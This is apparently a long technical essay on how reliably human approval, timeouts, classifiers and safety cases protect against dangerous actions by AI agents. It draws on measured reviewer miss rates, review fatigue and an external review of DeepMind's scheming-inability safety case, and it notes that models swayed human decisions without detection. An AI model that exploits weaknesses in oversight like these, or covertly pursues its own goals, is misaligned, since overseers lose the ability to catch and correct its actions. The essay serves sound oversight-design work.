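Suppose a car with a failing sensor has a 1 in 5 chance of crashing if it carries on, and a 1 in 500 chance per minute of a collision if it stops in its lane. If somebody moves it after 5 minutes, the chance of a collision is about 1%, so stopping reduces the risk by a factor of 20. If nobody comes for 50 minutes, the chance is about 9.5%, and the factor falls to about 2. The risk reduction credited to the stop therefore depends on how quickly someone moves the car, and a quick response is hardest to maintain when many cars stop at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. In Shinde and colleagues' transferability scale, a fallback belongs in the worst class if the place where it ends creates unacceptable secondary risk.

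An agent paused halfway through a data migration has a more definite deadline. Suppose it is moving a shop's orders to a new database and has blocked changes to the old one, so new orders collect in a queue. With 60% of the records copied, it finds some that don't match, stops and asks an employee what to do. The queue fills up after 90 minutes, and the shop then starts losing orders.

If 85% of replies arrive within 90 minutes, relying on the employee fails at least 15% of the time. The company could instead program the agent to roll back the migration. If the rollback takes 20 minutes, the agent has to start it by minute 70. Suppose that 80% of replies arrive before then and that the rollback fails one time in 100.

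| Arrangement | Probability of losing orders | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Employee alone, all replies correct | 15% | 6.7 |
| Rollback alone | 1% | 100 |
| Employee until minute 70, then rollback, all replies correct | 0.2 × 1% = 0.2% | 500 |
| The same, but 5% of replies wrongly tell the agent to continue | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2% = 4.2% | 24 |

In the third row, the employee reduces the risk by a further factor of 5 beyond the rollback, because a correct reply avoids a rollback that might fail. A person can therefore be given some credit alongside an imperfect holding state. But with an error rate of only 5%, the employee makes the loss of orders four times as likely as it would be with the rollback alone. The shop may still want the employee for the sake of the migration, which never finishes if it always rolls back, but not for the safety of the orders.

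The company could also change where the agent stops. If the agent copies the orders in small batches and leaves both databases consistent after each one, every gap between batches is an intermediate safe state in the IEC's sense. The agent can wait overnight if it escalates only in those gaps.

A distressed user is a much harder case. Suppose a user tells a company's chatbot that they want to kill themselves, and the chatbot stops answering and forwards the conversation to a human team. Stopping an agent protects a database because the agent's own action was the danger, but this user is in danger whether or not the chatbot acts, and sudden silence may add to that danger.

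If there is a holding state, it exists only under continuous control. The chatbot has to keep responding, give the number of a crisis line or the emergency services, and avoid making things worse until a person joins. But the company forwarded the conversation because it didn't trust the chatbot to handle it. Nobody can calculate the time available either, whereas the depot can work it out from the level and the flow rate. So the company can't rely on a team that replies within an hour, and even for a short wait it would need separate evidence of how the chatbot behaves.

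### A transition demand with a stop behind it

The UN's lane-keeping rule, Regulation No. 157, deals with the deadline by making the car act if the driver doesn't. An ordinary handover works like this:

1. The system issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over, and continues to drive. If it knows in advance that it will have to stop operating, for example at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough for the car to come to a halt before that point without the driver's help.
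2. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must intensify the warning within 4 seconds.
3. At least 10 seconds after the demand, the system starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared.
4. The car comes to a standstill and doesn't move off again until the driver makes it do so.

The driver can take over at any point in this sequence. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre at once. While the system is driving, it must monitor whether the driver is available, for example whether they are in the seat, wearing the belt and showing signs of attention.

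The car therefore has to keep itself safe for much longer than 10 seconds. Braking from 130 kilometres an hour at 4 metres per second squared takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres, so the system has to control the car for about 19 seconds after the demand. The driver may make the stop unnecessary by taking over, but the regulation requires the manoeuvre no matter how reliable the manufacturer thinks the driver is.

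The stop at the end isn't always a safe state. The original 2020 regulation limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, which in practice meant traffic jams, where a car that stops in its lane surprises few people. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 kilometres an hour and allowed automatic lane changes. Stopping in the lane is much more dangerous at motorway speed, so the ability to reach the shoulder matters more.

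Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping. WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations, has also worked on general rules for automated driving systems, which it planned to adopt in June 2026. In June 2024 it endorsed guidelines as groundwork for them. Under the guidelines, a system without a user who is ready to take over should go directly to a minimal risk condition. A system that hands over to a user should go to that condition if the handover fails. Every system should therefore have its own fallback, whether or not it can hand over to a user. The guidelines also call for a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of vehicles in service, so the manufacturer would have to support the claim that its fallback works.

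### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, had the opposite arrangement. The car was a modified Volvo controlled by Uber's developmental driving system, with a human operator behind the wheel. On the evening of 18 March 2018, it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last seconds before the collision.

| Time before impact | What happened |
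|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle. Over the next seconds it changes the classification several times. |
| 1.5 s | It plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | It recognises an imminent collision and suppresses braking for one second. |
| 0.2 s | The suppression ends. The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car gradually. |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes hold of the steering and disengages the system. |

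The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay because its system produced many false alarms, and braking hard for no reason is also dangerous. During that second the system could check the hazard, or the operator could take over. But the system gave no warning until the second had passed. The fastest of the attentive drivers in the BMW test near Phoenix needed 0.417 seconds to react, twice the time left.

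Even after the delay, the system would brake at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared only if this could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed the car gently, leaving the rest to the operator. If it had instead braked at the limit from 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 16 miles an hour rather than 39, according to a rough calculation that assumes no delay in the brakes.

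Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with these functions active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and struck the pedestrian at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators contributed. An attentive operator would probably have seen Herzberg in time. But the design relied on the operator to notice the hazard without an alert, and nothing kept the car safe if the operator didn't. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking active.

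### When nobody answers

For an AI agent, the equivalent design decision is what the agent does by default if no reply arrives. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a five-level autonomy scale for agents at financial institutions. The last column below follows from the paper's descriptions of those levels.

| Level | Human oversight | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every action requires explicit approval | The action doesn't happen |
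| 2 | A person may intervene, and actions execute after a timeout | The action goes ahead |
| 3 | A person reviews action logs daily | The action has already happened |
| 4 | The agent escalates exceptions, and routine actions go unreviewed | The scale doesn't specify |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions | The question doesn't arise |

Levels 1 and 2 may look identical to an employee who answers every request promptly. But when the employee is ill, the agent at level 1 does nothing harmful, while the agent at level 2 does everything it has proposed. A safety argument based only on the claim that "a human approves the agent's actions" could apply to either level.

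The gap at level 4 also matters, because an exception falls outside the agent's routine and the agent may have to wait for an answer in the middle of a task. A company that uses such a scale would need to add the default for each kind of exception.

Executing after a timeout can still be sensible for minor actions. If a share p of unanswered requests is harmful, going ahead costs less on average than refusing when

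p × cost of the harm < (1 − p) × cost of refusing a harmless action

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the agent loses $50 each time it refuses a harmless one, going ahead is cheaper than refusing as long as the harm would cost less than about $50,000. Deleting a draft email or a temporary file would probably cost less than that, but deleting a customer database that has no backup would cost more. The calculation assumes that harmful requests are no more likely than others to go unanswered. That may be wrong if the agent meets unusual problems mainly at night, when it runs long jobs and nobody is watching.

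Refusal isn't always the safe default either. Suppose an agent detects an intruder copying customer records at night and asks whether it may disconnect the server. If it waits until somebody wakes up, the intruder can keep copying. Disconnecting the server is the protective action, so the agent should do it if nobody replies, unless that would create a worse hazard elsewhere. Under Regulation No. 157, the system likewise performs the minimal risk manoeuvre after a timeout.

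The right default is therefore the outcome that stays safe longest without a person. A company can also test that default far more easily than it can test an employee. It can leave 299 independent requests unanswered in a test environment, and if the agent reaches the intended state every time, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.01. The tests need to include requests made halfway through a task, because an agent that waits correctly before a deletion may still leave a migration half finished.

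## How reliably people catch the dangerous actions of AI agents

A safe default protects the database until somebody replies, and then the protection depends on whether the reply is right. HSE assumes that a typical operator fails on one demand in ten, but that figure is meant for plant alarms. The largest measurement for people who approve an agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

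In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a separate AI model, called a classifier, checks the riskier actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two modes.

### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Refusing it counted as a catch and approving it as a miss. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

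The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands they saw early in a session, but only about 5% of those they saw after answering 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout a session.

In the terms of functional safety, each dangerous command is a demand, and each approval is a failure on demand.

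| Reviewer | Commands missed | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 910 of 1,053 | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Testers, early in a session | about 83% | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Classifier, same commands | 116 of 1,053 | 0.11 | 9.1 |

If an agent attempted 100 dangerous commands, the testers would miss about 86, the classifier 11 and HSE's typical operator 10. The classifier's miss rate is slightly too high for the SIL 1 band, and that band applies only if dangerous commands come less than once a year.

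In the same experiment, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed, so both caught 137 and both missed 110. If either one could have stopped a command, the pair would have missed 110, compared with 116 for the classifier alone. Adding the person therefore reduces the misses by a factor of only 1.05. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, and this dependence makes a second reviewer less useful.

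### How far these figures reach

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default on several of its plans. The planted commands were "clearly dangerous", which may also have made them easy to catch for a classifier that Anthropic built to block destructive and irreversible actions. An earlier version did worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in employees' sessions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That is a risk reduction factor of about 6. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

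The testers had nothing to lose, whereas a developer whose own production database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% is a group average that doesn't show how much individuals differ. Every tester may read about one prompt in seven, or about one tester in seven may read them all. In the second case, a company could do much better by testing each person with several planted commands and choosing those who catch them as overseers.

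The decline within a session is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command after 50 prompts. If testers who click quickly were more likely to get that far, part of the decline comes from their larger share of the remaining group rather than from individual testers getting worse during the session.

The 0.86 is evidence about permission prompts, not about human fallbacks in general, mainly because the experiment measured whether people caught one dangerous request among many routine ones. A depot operator who hears one alarm a month, or an overseer who receives two requests a day, works under very different conditions.

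Data from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous. Anthropic also graded sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using an AI model. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

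Many users see few permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some time bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had gone ahead under automatic approval. A safety argument that gives these users any credit for reviewing commands is counting a check they don't perform.

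### Why people miss dangerous requests

The obvious explanation for the fall from 17% to 5% is habituation, in which people respond less to a signal that keeps turning out to be harmless. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explores the consequences with a simulated reviewer who tires with each request. Past a certain point, sending this reviewer more requests lets more dangerous actions through. Because the simulation assumes the fatigue, it can't show how quickly real people tire.

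Habituation within a session explains only a small part of the misses. Testers who saw the command early, after answering few prompts, still missed it 83% of the time. A sandbox, which confines the agent to an area where it can do little harm, can remove most prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an 84% reduction in Claude Code, which would cut 50 prompts to 8. But if the person gave the remaining prompts the same attention as testers gave those early in a session, the person's risk reduction factor would rise only from 1.05 to 1.2.

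The rarity of real hazards probably matters more. In a visual search experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers missed targets about four times as often when few images contained one. Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command in a session, and most probably had little reason to expect it.

People catch a larger share of dangerous requests when those requests are common and easy to read. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day, in a session of about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6%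 of the unrequested ones, which gives a PFD of 0.40 and a risk reduction factor of 2.5.

That is more than four times the share Anthropic's testers caught, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to rarity alone. The unrequested actions were also milder. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. If that action is excluded, the share they blocked rises to 68%.

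Some approval prompts don't contain the information a reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports to approvals of such prompts. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Even an attentive reviewer who saw only that line would approve it, so the remedy is to include the missing information in the prompt.

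Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The study shows that medical training doesn't remove the bias, but the figure can't be converted into a probability of failure on demand (PFD) because it is a share of the errors rather than an error rate.

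A similar problem occurs when people check an agent's finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with a coding agent. Each participant encountered correct code, code that visibly failed, and code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. They remained highly confident even so, which means a company can't find out how well its overseers work by asking them.

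Over time, overseers may lose the skill they need to judge a request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator has for when it fails. The paper cites studies that link extended use of AI to weaker critical thinking and vigilance. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one of 12 regular users felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

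Loss of skill is the explanation with the weakest evidence from people who oversee agents. None of these studies measured how many dangerous actions the same overseer catches before and after a year of relying on an agent. If the effect is real, an hour-long test can't detect it, and a company that measures its overseers only once will come to overestimate how many dangerous actions they catch.

### Plan review

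Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. People evidently pay more attention to plans. A plan comes up less often than a command and describes the work in words, and the user usually has an opinion about how to do that work.

However, the 39% does not show how many dangers users catch, because they may reject a plan when they prefer another design or have thought of something to add. To measure how many they catch, Anthropic would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as it did with commands.

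Plan review also can't catch errors that begin after the plan is approved. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Only 37 of the errors began while an agent was scoping the task or deliberating about what to do, and some of that deliberation took place in the middle of a run. The other 58 began during later work, such as carrying out an action or interpreting its result. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers nevertheless treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do.

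A company could use plan review to catch a bad approach early, but it would still need a check on a command that deletes a database.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

When attention is limited, it makes sense to focus it on the cases most likely to be wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on covert misbehavior by agents in which targeted escalation improved detection by about 15% over reviewing everything, at the same false-alarm rate.

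How much this helps depends on how well the system recognises its own mistakes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 AI systems audit 750 hospital cases, for example to decide whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and any answer below a threshold would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

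reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy

The researchers set each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. An arrangement passed if they could show with 95% confidence that its reliability was at least 76%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to pass, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a clinician, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so the clinician would receive more of the cases that needed correction. For Sonnet 5, the formula gives about 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.9 = 0.856.

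The 0.9 in this calculation is Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that a reviewer would get 90% of the cases right. No clinician reviewed them. If the reviewer gets 80% right, the share of cases GPT-5.4 has to send rises to 68.8%, and Sonnet 5's share rises to 41.6%. With the original thresholds, GPT-5.4 passes only if the reviewer is right at least 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5 requires a reviewer who is right at least 67.7% of the time. Better selection of which cases to send therefore also makes the arrangement less sensitive to a poor reviewer.

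Even if clinicians are right 90% of the time, as assumed, their review reduces risk only modestly. Wrong answers fall from about 27% to 17% for GPT-5.4 (a factor of 1.6) and from about 27% to 14% for Sonnet 5 (a factor of 1.9). If clinicians reviewed every case, 10% of the answers would still be wrong, so no threshold could reduce wrong answers by a factor of more than about 2.8.

A system's confidence isn't always the best guide to what people should review. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested this on an AI model that works out which successive treatments a patient has received. The model's confidence mostly reflected the length of the patient's treatment history. Clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients to bring the remaining error down to 5% when cases were selected based on the evidence,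 28% fewer than when they were selected by confidence. If the location of every error had been known in advance, they would have needed to review 29.8%.

These results mainly concern which cases reach the reviewer, not whether the reviewer then decides correctly. In another part of Yan's study, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions automatically and escalated the other 10, including all 7 unrequested actions. Trigger coverage was 100%, and most of the prompts deserved a refusal. Removing routine prompts saved participants work, but they still approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% when they decided on all 18.

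Letting users set the rules didn't help either. A third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. This group blocked fewer unrequested actions than either of the others.

### Expert reviewers

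An expert who knows the database should do better than a hired tester, but there is little evidence for this. The 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test included some that employees had refused during their own work, so people with a stake in the outcome do catch some dangerous actions. The test set leaves out dangerous actions that both the employees and later checks missed, so it can't show what share employees catch.

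Anthropic says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August 2026 it still recommended that users review changes to such infrastructure themselves. The advice is reasonable, since an engineer may know things about a production system that don't appear in the agent's session. But the review has to be careful, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

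To find out how much an expert adds, a company could plant dangerous requests among the few high-stakes changes that its own engineers review.

### When the classifier returns control to the person

Auto mode still has a human fallback. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. If it is running without an interface, the process ends because there is nobody to ask.

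The trigger is fairly selective. The earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, so if the errors were independent, it would take 5,000 harmless actions on average to produce twenty false blocks. A session that reaches the limit probably contains either a real danger or a legitimate task that the classifier keeps misclassifying.

In the second case, the person is useful. Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier had missed and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Users know what they meant by "clean up the PR", so they can also approve a harmless task that the classifier has misunderstood.

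A human fallback can make things worse when the classifier has blocked a dangerous command three times and the agent tries it again. If the process ends, the command doesn't run. If a person decides instead, the command runs 86% of the time at the approval rate of Anthropic's testers, or 46% of the time at the rate for Yan's escalated actions. Somebody who knows about the three blocks may well be more careful, but Anthropic gives no figures for approvals after this handover.

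After the handover, the person decides in place of the classifier, in the sessions where a wrong approval is most likely to matter. An analyst therefore can't multiply the classifier's factor of 9 by the testers' 1.2 and claim a factor of about 11. That would be valid only if both checked the same command and either could stop it, and even then the experiment supports a combined factor of only about 9.6.

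Anthropic is stricter about some actions, such as sending secrets or private code to an outside destination, which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A single careless click is then not enough to cause the harm, as with a machine that needs a separate start command after a reset.

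## What a safety case for an AI agent can claim for escalation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a shop wants an AI agent to maintain the live database that holds its customers' orders. The agent must ask an employee before making any irreversible change, and the shop must state in its safety case how much protection this rule provides.

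If the agent would destroy needed data six times a year without safeguards, and the shop can tolerate one such loss in 20 years, the safeguards together have to reduce the risk by a factor of 6 × 20 = 120. The shop can claim no numerical credit for the approval step, a factor of up to 10, or a factor above 10. The other safeguards then have to supply a factor of 120 if the shop claims no credit, 12 if it claims 10, and 4 if it claims 30.

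The table lists the evidence for each claim, with 30 as the example of a factor above 10. The test numbers come from the rule for successes in a row, at 95% confidence.

| Evidence on | No numerical credit | Factor of up to 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard definition | Every route by which the agent can destroy data | A written list of the irreversible changes covered | The same list, and an argument that it is complete |
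| Trigger coverage | None for the person | The agent asks in 149 of 149 planted situations (98%) | The agent asks in 299 of 299 (99%) |
| Time | None for the person | The agent waits without limit, or late replies count as failures | The same, and the wait survives crashes and restarts |
| Independence | The automatic safeguard needs neither the agent nor the reviewer | The request shows facts read directly from the database | Trigger, display and block all run outside the agent |
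| Human performance | None | Reviewers refuse 36 of 36 planted requests (at most 8% missed) | Reviewers refuse 149 of 149 (at most 2% missed) |
| Staffing | Enough people to keep work moving | A trained reviewer on every shift, with the workload used in the tests | The same, with separate results for each shift |
| Default without a reply | No change | No change, tested with unanswered requests | The same, including requests made halfway through a task |

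### No numerical credit

With this claim, an employee still reviews every request, but the calculation assumes that the employee approves all the harmful ones. An automatic safeguard therefore has to provide the whole factor of 120.

The shop could block destructive commands from the agent's account at the database server. A small separate program would carry out approved deletions, but only after copying the affected data to storage that the agent can't reach. If the program keeps each copy for two years, somebody should notice a missing table before its copy expires, even if the table is needed only once a year. To show that copying and restoring fail at most once in 120 attempts, the shop needs 358 test deletions, each followed by a successful restore. A script could run these tests overnight.

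The case passes if the tests succeed and the agent has no other route to the data. It fails if, for example, the agent can delete the copies or reach the database through an administrator's password left in a configuration file. The result doesn't depend on who is on duty. The employee may still save the shop an afternoon of restoring orders, but that benefit isn't part of the claim.

### A factor of up to 10

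Here the approval step as a whole may fail on at most one harmful change in ten. If the agent asks in 98% of cases and the software works in 99.9%, the reviewer may miss about 8%:

PFD = 1 − 0.98 × 0.999 × 0.92 ≈ 0.099

The factor of 10 covers the agent's waiting and the reviewer together, so the shop can't claim another factor for the waiting.

If the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, the risk reduction factor would be about 1.15. The case also fails if the agent proceeds after ten minutes without a reply and many replies take longer than that. The case has a reasonable chance of passing if reviewers get a few requests a day and each request shows how many rows the command would affect and when somebody last used them.

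A reviewer needs a miss rate well below the 8% limit to have a good chance of passing the human test. A reviewer who misses 4% of harmful requests has only a 23% chance of refusing 36 in a row, and one who misses 1% has a 70% chance.

The shop still needs a factor of 12 from elsewhere, and could get it by making deletions reversible for 30 days. If somebody notices the missing data in time in 95% of cases and the restore works in 99% of those, the PFD is 1 − 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.06, a factor of 17. Together, the two safeguards would reduce the risk by a factor of about 170.

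Multiplying the probability of a mistaken approval by the probability that nobody notices the loss in time assumes that the two are independent, which is doubtful here. A reviewer may approve the deletion of a tax archive because nobody has opened it for months, and for the same reason nobody misses it within the 30-day retention period. A longer retention period helps more than a second reviewer, who would see the same unused archive.

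### A factor above 10

If escalation is claimed to reduce risk by a factor of 30, the reviewer may miss only about 2% of harmful requests, even if the agent asks about 99% of them. To support that claim, the reviewer must refuse 149 planted test requests in a row. At two tests a week, this would take the shop almost a year and a half, compared with 18 weeks for the 36 refusals in the previous claim. For a plant alarm with a claim this high, HSE would apply IEC 61511 to the whole chain.

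The shop might succeed with a very narrow claim, covering a single command that the database server detects and the reviewer judges by a fixed rule, such as refusing unless there is a tested backup and a signed change order. But software can check for both, just as a relay could replace the operator who meets every precondition of the refinery tool. Once software enforces the rule, the credit goes to the software, and the reviewer's error rate hardly matters.

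### What differs from a plant alarm

The depot's alarm is for one known event, because a tank can overflow in only one place. An agent can destroy the shop's data with a delete command, a faulty migration script, a lost encryption key or a changed setting that makes the backups expire, and the safety case will probably not list every such possibility. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), warns that vague specifications undermine even the definition of a tolerable level of safety, because the safety function depends on the specification. The instruction "Ask before anything irreversible" is vague in this sense.

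The depot's trigger is a gauge or a switch, but the agent's trigger may be its own judgment that a change is irreversible. In that case, the model that makes the mistake also determines whether a human is alerted.

TR 5469 classifies AI in safety-related systems by how it is used and by how far existing methods can establish that the technology is safe. At usage level A1, AI makes automated decisions inside the safety-related system. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function is needed. At level D, separation such as a sandbox keeps AI from having any effect on the safety function. Ordinary software libraries can fall in Class I, where existing standards apply. Deep learning models more often fall in Class II, which needs additional methods, or Class III, for which the report identifies no adequate methods except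 at level D.

If the model's output determines when to escalate to a human, the model is at level A1 and probably in one of the two harder classes. If a fixed rule in the database server determines this instead, the rule can be in Class I and the model moves to level C. The shop can switch to a fixed rule without improving the model.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend a similar separation, in which the model only proposes actions and software outside it authorises them. Low-risk actions may run automatically, medium-risk actions need a person's confirmation, and high-risk actions need independent verification. If it is unclear where an instruction came from, the system should refuse. The article is a perspective piece without new experiments, so it supports the design but gives no failure rate for it.

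A depot operator can also compare the alarm with a flow reading, while the shop's employee may see only the agent's account of what it wants to do and why. As a remedy, TR 5469 mentions giving the supervisor a simulation of what each decision would lead to. The shop could run the proposed change on a copy of the database and show the employee which orders disappear.

Finally, updating the model can change its behavior, whereas technicians usually replace a worn valve with one of the same type. The new version may attempt different changes, request approval at different times and word its requests more persuasively, even though the approval screen looks the same.

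### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm when used inside the company, even if it covertly pursued its own goals. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

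The stealth requirement depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill. Carmakers rely on the driver in a similar way when they rate a hazard. DeepMind did not assign the overseers a failure probability, but its conclusion depends on them doing their job well.

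Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining the argument. One of their three counter-cases is that its reliance on human oversight is unjustified. They give these grounds:

- DeepMind doesn't specify the oversight. Its case leaves out who reviews the model's work, what they may approve, how fast they can intervene, and how anyone would shut the model down.
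- Ordinary oversight has failed before. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither required any stealth.
- AI systems differ from employees. They work faster, produce more than people can read, and can make the same mistake in many copies at once.
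- Oversight in practice will probably be weaker than DeepMind assumed, because companies save money by relaxing it and people check less as they come to trust a system.
- Overseers are open to automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed human decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

They add that if AI helps write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of what it oversees.

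The first ground is the strongest, because nobody can estimate how well an unspecified arrangement works. The historical examples are mixed when judged by Barrett and colleagues' definition of severe harm, which is more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss is below that threshold, but CrowdStrike's is above it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. One clear example is still enough to refute a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.

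The counter-case shows that the published argument doesn't support its conclusion, but not that oversight inside DeepMind is poor. The reviewers had no access to internal documents and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy or meant it only as research. DeepMind had already listed several of the same objections. It clarified its main claim before the review began and had the chance to comment on a draft, but it doesn't appear to have published a reply.

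The same criticism would apply to the shop's safety case if the shop wrote only that "a human approves irreversible changes". A reviewer would want to know which employee approves them, what information the request contains, whether the employee is free to refuse, and what happens if a request arrives at three in the morning.

### Keeping the credit up to date

Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state how long it is valid and which changes, such as a model update or a wider range of uses, should trigger a new evaluation. For the shop, this means continuing to test the approval step after the claim has passed.

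Suppose the shop claims a factor of 10 and plants two harmful requests a week. It could keep the credit as long as reviewers have missed no more than one of the latest 58, which supports a miss rate below 8%. If the true miss rate rose to 20%, the second miss would come after ten planted requests on average, or five weeks. The shop would expect about 0.5 real harmful requests in that time, so it has a fair chance of noticing the decline before it loses data. However, checking a moving count every week gives less than 95% confidence, because a weak team gets many chances to pass.

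Response times can reveal problems that the misses don't. If the agent waits indefinitely, a slow reply does no damage, but many slow replies may lead a manager to add a timeout, which would invalidate the claim. If the median response time falls from three minutes to ten seconds, the reviewers have probably stopped reading the requests, even if they haven't yet missed a planted one.

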